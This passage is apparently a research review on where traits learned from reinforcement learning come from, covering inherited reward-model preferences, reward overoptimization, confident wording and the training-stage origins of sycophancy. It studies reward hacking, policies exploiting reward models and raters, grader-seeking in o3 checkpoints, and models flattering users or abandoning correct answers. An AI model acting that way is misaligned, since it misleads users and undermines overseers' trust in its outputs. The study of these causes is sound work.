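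A list of influential comparisons also needs a description of what they have in common. Min and colleagues show one way to produce this description, using a simulation based on HelpSteer2. A simulated expert and non-expert judged responses by the same four attributes, including correctness and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The researchers ranked the non-expert's comparisons by their influence on the expert's validation set, then trained a classifier to separate the helpful comparisons from the harmful ones by their attribute scores. Using the classifier to correct the non-expert's weights raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. Real comparisons won't come with known attribute scores, but automatically discovered features could replace them.

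The researchers flipped the labels of the most harmful comparisons and retrained the reward model, which improved its accuracy on the validation sets. They had used those same sets to select the comparisons, so the improvement is probably larger than it would be on new sets. They didn't train a policy. They also can't check their approximation of H against the exact value, and its error may grow with model size.

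### Preferences that came with the starting model

A reward model's preference can come partly from the language model it starts from, although both kinds of search assume that it came from the comparisons. Christian and colleagues found, for example, that Llama-based reward models favoured words about achievement and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

They measured this difference with 263 words from a list that psychologists had validated and 54 versions of a question that calls for a one-word answer. Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst. The two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect, and the differences reversed when the question asked about the worst thing. The differences also appeared among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for training. On average, the top ten answers of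 the Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

Those reward models came from various developers and differed in other ways, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings and saving checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Training on the comparisons moved both models towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model came to score words such as "families" higher.

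The final gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the number of comparisons grew from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities.

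An inherited preference seems most likely to survive when the responses in the dataset hardly vary in the relevant attribute, because the comparisons then do little to change it. Saved checkpoints can help identify inherited preferences. A preference that is strong early in training and then weakens is probably inherited, while one that grows during training probably comes from the comparisons.

The evidence for inherited preferences comes mostly from one-word answers to questions about values. Christian and colleagues didn't test whether a preference for lists or for agreeing with the user can also be inherited. The 1,000 flipped labels in Chatbot Arena show that a fairly small number of comparisons can outweigh whatever the starting model contributed, at least for refusals.

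## Rater preference, reward model error and policy exploitation as separate causes

Suppose a policy writes lists almost everywhere, its reward model scores lists higher, and lists won more often than they lost in the comparisons. A rater preference for lists is only one of several causes compatible with these facts.

If a model often writes lists after reinforcement learning, the cause may well be a faithful rater preference, meaning that the raters prefer lists and the reward model has learned exactly how much. In reward model misgeneralization, the reward model scores lists higher than the raters' preferences justify, or rewards them in answers where the raters don't want them. In policy exploitation, the reward model scores ordinary lists roughly correctly, but the policy has learned to write an unusual kind of list that the reward model scores far too highly. The model may also have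 written lists just as often before reinforcement learning, in which case the reward didn't cause the habit.

The right remedy depends on the cause. New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates lists, but they won't help if the raters themselves like lists, because the new data will contain the same preference.

### A test for each cause

To separate the causes, one can show raters counterfactual pairs, with and without a list, and score the same pairs with the reward model. Let G be the reward gap on these pairs and B the raters' average log-odds of choosing the list. The two are equal if the reward model has learned the raters' preference correctly, so its error is

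$$E = G - B$$

The test needs one set of pairs made from ordinary responses, like those in the comparisons, and another made from the trained policy's responses.

If raters choose the list in 62% of ordinary pairs, B, the log-odds of that choice, is about 0.49, and a reward gap of 0.5 would match their preference. If the gap were 1.5, about a third of the reward for lists would reflect what raters want and the rest would be reward model error. Suppose instead that the gap on ordinary pairs is 0.5, but the trained policy writes nested lists with a heading over every sentence. If the gap on those responses is 0.9 and raters choose the list only 40% of the time, B is −0.41 and the error is 1.3. In this case the reward model is accurate on ordinary pairs, and the error appears because the policy has moved to responses that the reward model had not learned to score.

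| Cause | Trait before reinforcement learning | Error on ordinary responses | Error on the policy's responses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | As common as afterwards | Any | Any | Change the demonstrations, or penalise the trait |
| Faithful rater preference | Less common | About zero, and raters choose the trait | About zero | Accept the trait, change the raters' instructions, or override their preference with a penalty |
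| Reward model misgeneralization | Less common | Positive | Usually positive | Add comparisons that separate the trait from quality, and retrain the reward model |
| Policy exploitation | Less common | About zero | Positive | Optimise less, or collect comparisons of the policy's own responses |

A trait can have more than one of these causes. An audit of ordinary responses can't rule out exploitation, so an audit also needs to cover the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove a similar limit for audits of bias corrections.

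Comparing how often raters and reward models pick the list is simpler than comparing log-odds, but it can mislead, because raters' choices vary while a reward model's scores are fixed. If every rater picks the list 62% of the time, a majority of three raters will pick it in 68% of pairs. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would add 0.49 points for the list, and so would score it higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs. This 32-percentage-point gap arises without any error in the reward model. It is harder to explain a difference this way when raters usually reject what the reward model usually favours.

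### Five traits on ordinary responses

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared raters and reward models on length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they had GPT-4o produce 100 counterfactual pairs, using double rewrites to cancel the rewriter's side effects. Three people judged each pair, and four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork comparisons, scored it.

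Raters and reward models both favoured the structured answer in about 90% of pairs, so on simple questions from Chatbot Arena the reward models' preference for lists seems to reflect the raters' own. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60% of pairs, but raters preferred it in only 34%. The reward models also scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, while raters more often chose the specific one.

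For jargon, the figures were 48% for the reward models and 21% for the raters. The reward models were roughly neutral towards jargon, so their error was failing to penalise it. Training on a neutral score would leave a policy's existing jargon in place but wouldn't explain a large increase.

Sycophancy shows why similar percentages don't prove that a reward model reproduces raters' preferences faithfully. Raters chose the agreeing answer about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often, yet they disagreed on 41% of individual pairs, compared with about 50% if their choices had been unrelated. For jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, compared with 49% for unrelated choices, so the reward models evidently hadn't learned which uses of jargon people would mind.

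Some of this disagreement is noise among the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures imply that all three raters chose the same answer in only about 16% of length pairs and 22% of sycophancy pairs. Three coin flips would match 25% of the time, though raters could also declare a tie. A majority vote on a single pair therefore means little. The overall percentages are more reliable, but with 100 pairs they have a margin of error of about 10 points.

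The length result is also limited to padding, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Raters might well prefer a policy's longer answers if they are longer because they contain more information.

To connect the errors to the training data, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Raters in the controlled pairs also preferred structure, but they did not prefer jargon. The likely reason for the mismatch is that jargon in real responses often comes with expertise or detail, so the reward models learned to tolerate it. The people who judged the controlled pairs may also have had different tastes from those who labelled Skywork. In either case, a trait's win rate in the comparisons is not enough to show that raters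 like it.

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which a response with the trait loses. They took pairs where neither response had the trait, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the original winner. After fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per trait, the reward models' disagreement with raters fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 points for jargon. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. For length, the share of pairs in which the reward models favoured the longer answer fell by 15 points, but disagreement with raters fell by only 3, well within the margin of error.

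Disagreement rose by 5 points for structure and 4 for sycophancy. These increases are also within the margin of error, but one would expect them from the wrong remedy, because the new comparisons always penalise the trait, while raters liked structure and were divided about sycophancy. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models, so they can't say whether it would have been less vague.

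They also tested three commercial language models as judges, which favoured the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for raters. Replacing a learned reward model with a judge model may therefore produce more sycophancy than the raters' preferences would.

### Errors that appear under optimisation

The classic evidence on exploitation dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from models that are small by current standards. The main difficulty was cost, because measuring how a reward model's errors grow during training would require people to judge new responses at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models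 on 90,000 of them. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The best-of-N score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning score at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N stops helping at d = 2.5, which corresponds to drawing about 1,400 responses. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using draws of up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for draws of up to 60,000.

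In this experiment the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so only errors in the proxy can explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues distinguish random noise from extrapolation error. Noise wastes some of the optimisation but under simple assumptions can't lower the gold score, and they attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping.

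Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than guessing. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They measured only the overall score, so the experiment shows when exploitation starts to do more harm than good, but not which traits are involved.

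Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much more data would help in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, doubling the largest dataset would add only about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they have not tested the rule on trained policies, and they have not tested it with human raters.

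A gold model isn't available for a real reward, but other reward models trained on the same comparisons can expose some errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest, for example, averaged 69.2% on chatbot responses, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

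A high score that other reward models don't confirm is therefore a sign of exploitation. Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce how much the policy gains from the mistakes of any one. On a summarisation task, a judge scored best-of-64 summaries above the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time when they were chosen by averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when the five shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% when a single reward model chose them. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes successors that need less compute, including ensembles that share most of their weights and reward models made by averaging the parameters of several.

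Averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. In the chatbot experiment, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries from policies trained for quality doubled in length, and those from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the reward models had extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

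Optimisation could also have produced the lists by amplifying a small rater preference that the reward model learned faithfully. If the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time, reaching 50% means multiplying their odds by 11.5. At an optimisation strength of β = 10 (a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1), a reward gap of 0.24 would be enough. A reward model would correctly learn that gap if raters chose the list in 56% of otherwise equal pairs. Lists would then appear in about 8.9% of preferred responses and 7.1% of rejected ones, which is hard to distinguish from "about 8%" of each. The only way to tell whether this happened is to ask raters about the policy's lists.

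Besides being reinforced for whatever scores well, a policy may also act on what it believes about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, wants the opposite. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader, and this difference grew during reinforcement learning.

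A model like this could adopt a trait because it wrongly believes the grader rewards that trait. Scoring its responses would then show no reward gap, so none of the tests in the table would find the cause. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this disposition from reward hacking, because a policy can learn a narrow trick that scores well without representing the grader.

### Confident wording, a mixed case

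Language models often state wrong answers with confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express how sure they were. On average, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Some of this overconfidence appears during training on preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two models, before and after that training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before the training and were mostly high after it. But preference training doesn't always have this effect. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence rose only with the length penalty.

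Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward model. They made two copies of each response from RewardBench, and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to the end of one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the end of the other. ArmoRM and other reward models tended to score the copy with the high rating higher, even when RewardBench marks the response as the worse of two answers to a prompt. *One Bias After Another* similarly found that reward models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

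Raters share the preference for confident text to some extent. Zhou and colleagues examined the comparisons used to train reward models and found that people are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Movva and colleagues found the same in HH-RLHF. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated responses and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones.

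Raters therefore do seem to dislike hedging, and reward models seem to extend that dislike too far. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned from raters that "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2" after a wrong answer. They probably extended a general preference for confident text to a format that few raters had seen, or inherited the preference from the language model they started from. Measuring how much of the effect comes from raters and how much from the reward models would require showing raters the same pairs, which Leng and colleagues didn't do.

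A flat penalty on confident wording would be a poor remedy, since a correct answer should sound confident. Leng and colleagues instead tried to make the reward for confidence depend on quality. In one version, they fine-tuned the reward model to favour high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. In the other, they left the reward model alone and changed the reward during training to

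$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

where r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose the running average is 0. A response that scores 1 receives 1.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 if it states 0.1. A response that scores −1 receives −1.8 and −0.2 respectively, so on a poor answer it pays to admit doubt.

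Both versions brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than ordinary PPO did. On school mathematics problems, the version with the fine-tuned reward model cut a Llama model's average mismatch by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Prompting for confidence ratings during training without correcting the reward worked less well. This is good evidence that the reward affects behaviour, because the trait changed when the researchers changed the reward.

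Neither version checks whether an answer is true. One uses the raters' choice as the sign of a good answer, and the other uses a score above the running average. If raters chose a confident wrong answer, the corrected reward model will learn to favour confidence in it.

### When raters are misled

All these tests use raters' choices as the standard, but raters can be wrong about what serves them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that a response's assertiveness influences which errors people report in it, and that overall preference scores underweight factual errors. A reward model that learns these choices perfectly will pass the test for a faithful preference, even though the raters would presumably not endorse that preference if someone pointed out the errors.

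Zhou and colleagues showed how this can harm users. They gave people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the system about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and nearly as often when it began to state an answer without expressing certainty or doubt. When it expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. In a longer version of the experiment, participants also learned whether each answer was right. Five confident but wrong answers among the first 20 questions lowered their scores, which stayed lower in later rounds, when the system's wording was reliable again.

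Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves this problem out, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. They cite the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In such a case, the reward model may match its raters' judgments exactly. The policy is exploiting the raters, and a reward model that predicted their judgments more accurately would only teach it to do so more reliably.

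Developers can detect this by repeating the test with raters who are harder to mislead because they have more time, relevant expertise or access to the correct answer. Suppose raters choose the confident version of a wrong answer 62% of the time when they judge quickly, but 20% of the time after seeing the correct answer. The log-odds of choosing it fall from 0.49 to −1.39. A reward model that scores the confident version 0.5 higher then closely matches the quick judgements but is off by 1.9 from the informed ones. More comparisons from hurried raters would not reduce that error, so the developer has to improve the conditions raters judge in.

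To test vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions about research on language processing. They doubted that crowdworkers could judge the answers, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves. Their agreement figures imply that all three chose the same answer in about 57% of pairs, far more often than the crowdworkers did for length. But these three researchers had designed the study and regarded vagueness as a flaw, so independent experts would have been better judges. For the hardest questions, even experts with plenty of time may not be able to tell which answer is right.

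## Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other reinforcement-learned trait. They usually trace it to the preference data, arguing that raters like agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. Recent measurements of open models at each stage of training suggest that this explains some kinds of sycophancy much better than others.

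### The first full trace

The explanation rests largely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from 2023 for four kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, the assistant gives more positive feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claims to like it. In answer sycophancy, it adopts a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests. In mimicry sycophancy, it repeats the user's misattribution when analysing a poem, although it can name the right poet when asked. In the fourth kind, it wrongly admits a mistake when the user challenges a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", as Claude 1.3 did on 98% of questions.

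To find out what raters had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, and how closely they matched the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on all the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

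Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an assertive tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but according to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training can amplify a bias this small.

The feature covers more than sycophancy, since a vegetarian recipe for a user who doesn't eat meat also matches the user's preferences. The regression also holds truthfulness constant, and truthfulness itself made a response more likely to win. Agreeing with a false belief therefore helps a response on one feature and hurts it on the other, and the regression doesn't directly show which effect is larger.

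In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they wrote a correction without an explanation, then generated a correction with an explanation and a convincing answer that agreed with the user.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of this may be a preference for detail, since the bare correction had none. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

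Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one correcting a misconception with an explanation and the other sycophantically agreeing with it. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Since they weren't the users who held the false beliefs, they probably made mistakes because they found the wrong answer convincing, not because it flattered them.

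The test was deliberately difficult. Each sycophantic answer was the one that an earlier reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so it was far more persuasive than a typical one. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

### What optimisation did to each kind

The Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses per prompt reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In another run, with a different policy and reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

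The same reward model reduced mimicry under best-of-N but increased it in reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different starting models, which may explain the difference. It may also arise because best-of-N selects among answers to the test prompts, while reinforcement learning uses other prompts. A habit that scores well on the training prompts could spread to questions about poems. In that case, a reward gap measured only on the poem questions would wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning reduces mimicry.

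Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation and had the reward model score the same responses again. Selecting by these scores consistently produced less sycophantic answers. Selecting by the ordinary scores had therefore rejected answers that were more truthful and that the same reward model ranked higher with the added request.

For each of the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers. At least one answer was truthful for about 75% of these misconceptions, but the reward model picked a truthful answer for only about 25%. So the reward can reduce sycophancy overall and still leave a lot of it.

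The trace is incomplete in two ways. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and the researchers think pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. They also didn't measure how optimisation changed the model's tendency to give way when challenged.

### Flattery in personal advice

Much flattery involves no false claim. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They compared eight models' answers with human-written ones on 3,027 requests for personal advice.

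They then looked for the same behaviours in comparisons, using 1,404 advice questions from three preference datasets. The table's last column shows whether the preferred responses had significantly more of each behaviour than the rejected ones.

| Behaviour | Models | People | More common in preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% | Yes |
| Indirect language, such as hedged suggestions | 87% | 20% | Yes |
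| Advice to cope with a situation and not change it | 53% | 17% | No difference found |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% | No difference found |

Of the 1,404 questions, 946 came from PRISM, where the person who asked also rated the answers, so this is partly evidence about how users rate answers that flatter them. But the comparison doesn't control for length, and a longer answer has more room for a reassuring sentence.

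Raters seem to reward a flattering manner more than flattering advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a preference for the manner might still lead to the other behaviours during training, but they don't test this.

In a separate test on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster about 42% of the time. The preference data had no equivalent judgements, so it can't show whether raters reward this kind of approval.

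### Measuring how far a claim moves a model

If raters' choices were the main source of sycophancy, a model should show little of it before training on preferences. Studies have reported conflicting results on this for years.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings on where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a user's biography and opinion, then asked for the model's own view. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in large base models, but instruction tuning increased it. However, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

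Later studies also disagree about how often base models give way when a user objects to an answer. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time. Gupta and colleagues (2026), who inserted cues into the prompts of base and post-trained models, concluded that base models "barely cave". Blank and colleagues (2026) found that the tendency to give way grows mainly during the preference stage of training.

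Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the usual measure, the share of answers that change. An answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the model by more than the original answer's lead over the suggested option. The share therefore depends on both how strongly the claim influenced the model and how large that lead was.

To separate the two, they used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Let p₀ be the probabilities without a claim, p those with it, a the model's own answer and x the option that the user suggests. Then

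$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}$$

The initial gap measures firmness, and the push measures the influence of the claim. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct option a probability of 60% and a wrong option, B, 15%, a log-probability gap of 1.39. After the user adds "I think the answer is B", the probabilities are 35% and 45%. The gap has fallen by 1.64 to −0.25, and the model's answer has changed to B. A post-trained model that starts at 98% and 0.5% has a gap of 5.28, and the same reduction leaves the correct option 38 times as likely as B. Counting changed answers would make the second model look unaffected, although the user's claim shifted the gap equally in both models.

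This matters because post-training makes models much firmer. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over the next option by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on three of the datasets changed by only a few points. A released model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. It will also be harder to correct when its own answer is wrong.

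### Two behaviours with different origins

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Yao and colleagues varied the source of the claim (the user, a professor, or a stranger who is almost always wrong) and the strength of the wording, then ranked the versions by how strongly each swayed the model. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor had more influence than the unreliable stranger. In 196 of 200 cases, the comparison had the same result in the base model and the released model trained from it.

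Part of the push comes from merely mentioning an option, not from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it produced at least half as much push as a professor's claim. In base models, a claim by a professor or the user added only about 1 to the push from a mere mention. Post-training raised this addition to between 2 and 4 in three lineages, but it stayed about the same in models built on Llama 3.1. The ranking of sources therefore comes from pretraining, but some post-training recipes make the most credible sources much more influential.

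In conversation, the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". They gave up no more than 20% of these answers at most levels of firmness, and almost none of the ones they held most firmly. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly.

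Naming a wrong option had a stronger effect. Post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up firm answers nearly as readily as less firm ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's objection as evidence should be harder to move when its answer is firmer. Qwen2.5 Instruct came closest to that pattern, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

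The contrast with base models is less clear here. The Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions, whether its answer was firm or not. So the evidence that base models don't give way is strongest for objections that name no alternative. All these results concern single-letter answers, and a model that reasons before replying might behave differently.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) gives another reason not to treat sycophancy as one behaviour. The study examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations with social pressure. A classifier given only the responses identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The perfect separation may partly reflect differences between the situations, but it suggests that similar flattering answers can have different causes.

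### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Post-training includes both demonstrations and comparisons, and only the comparisons fit the usual explanation. Yao and colleagues could separate the two stages in only two lineages, OLMo-2 and Tülu 3. In Tülu 3, the model gave in to a bare objection most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage after supervised fine-tuning. But the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter once the user objected, so the effect of fine-tuning can't be measured there. The evidence that demonstrations introduced the behaviour therefore comes only from Tülu 3.

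Both lineages used DPO, which has no separate reward model. In theory DPO leads to the same ideal policy as KL-regularised training, but standard DPO doesn't score new responses from the policy during training. These experiments can therefore show whether a preference stage changed behaviour, but not whether a learned reward favoured giving way.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured a wider range of behaviours in three open pipelines. They tested how often models abandoned correct answers after a series of rebuttals, how often models agreed with opinions in Perez's questions, and how models scored on Cheng and colleagues' measures of social sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage. The preference stage again used DPO or a close relative.

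| Behaviour | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
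| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. That figure understates how much preference training sometimes contributed. Tülu 3's sycophancy on opinions rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and DPO contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. OLMo 3's largest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

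The base models in the first three rows gave way so often that they seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' results, but the type of objection probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, which a base model may process like any other claim in its prompt. Tülu 3's base model is the same Llama 3.1 model that Yao and colleagues tested. It gave way 59% of the time to these rebuttals and about half the time when Yao and colleagues' user named an alternative, but far less often to a bare objection. The falls in these rows don't show that training made the models less deferential, because Yang and colleagues didn't control for firmness.

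They also used each final model's activations to compute a direction that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly training examples pointed along it. Demonstrations and comparisons had broadly similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as comparisons. In every pipeline, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of demonstrations.

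However, an average is a poor measure of what a model learns from comparisons, which depends on the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues found that chosen responses did score higher than rejected ones in all three pipelines.

The demonstrations may also reflect raters' preferences indirectly. Many were written by stronger language models that had themselves gone through preference training. A new model that imitates their answers could pick up a habit that began with human comparisons several models earlier. Testing this would require the stronger models' training records, which their developers don't publish. Outsiders also can't repeat these measurements on GPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025, because they don't have its intermediate checkpoints.

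### What the comparisons can explain

The evidence for the preference-data explanation is strongest for biased feedback. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured responses that matched the user's views, and feedback sycophancy rose in both reinforcement learning runs. Even here, nobody has removed the relevant comparisons and retrained to see whether the rise disappears.

The comparisons probably contribute to reassuring and indirect language. Raters chose responses with more of both, but in Yang and colleagues' models these behaviours increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before training used the comparisons. Accepting a user's framing needs a different explanation, since base models already do it often and Cheng and colleagues found no preference for it among raters.

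Models begin to defer to an answer suggested in the prompt during pretraining. Preference training may strengthen this tendency, since it rose in one of Sharma and colleagues' runs, but best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced it.

Giving way to an objection that gives no reasons seems to come from post-training, but its link to raters' choices is the weakest. No experiment described here measured a reward gap for this habit and then followed it through training against that reward. A good first step in tracing it is to search the demonstrations for conversations in which the assistant apologises and changes a correct answer. Repeating the fine-tuning without those conversations would test whether they are the cause.

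## Length and formatting preferences in chatbot comparisons

A program can count the words and list items in a response, so length and formatting are easier to trace than sycophancy. In a few experiments, researchers have changed the comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy to see whether the trait changed too.

### How much of the reward was length

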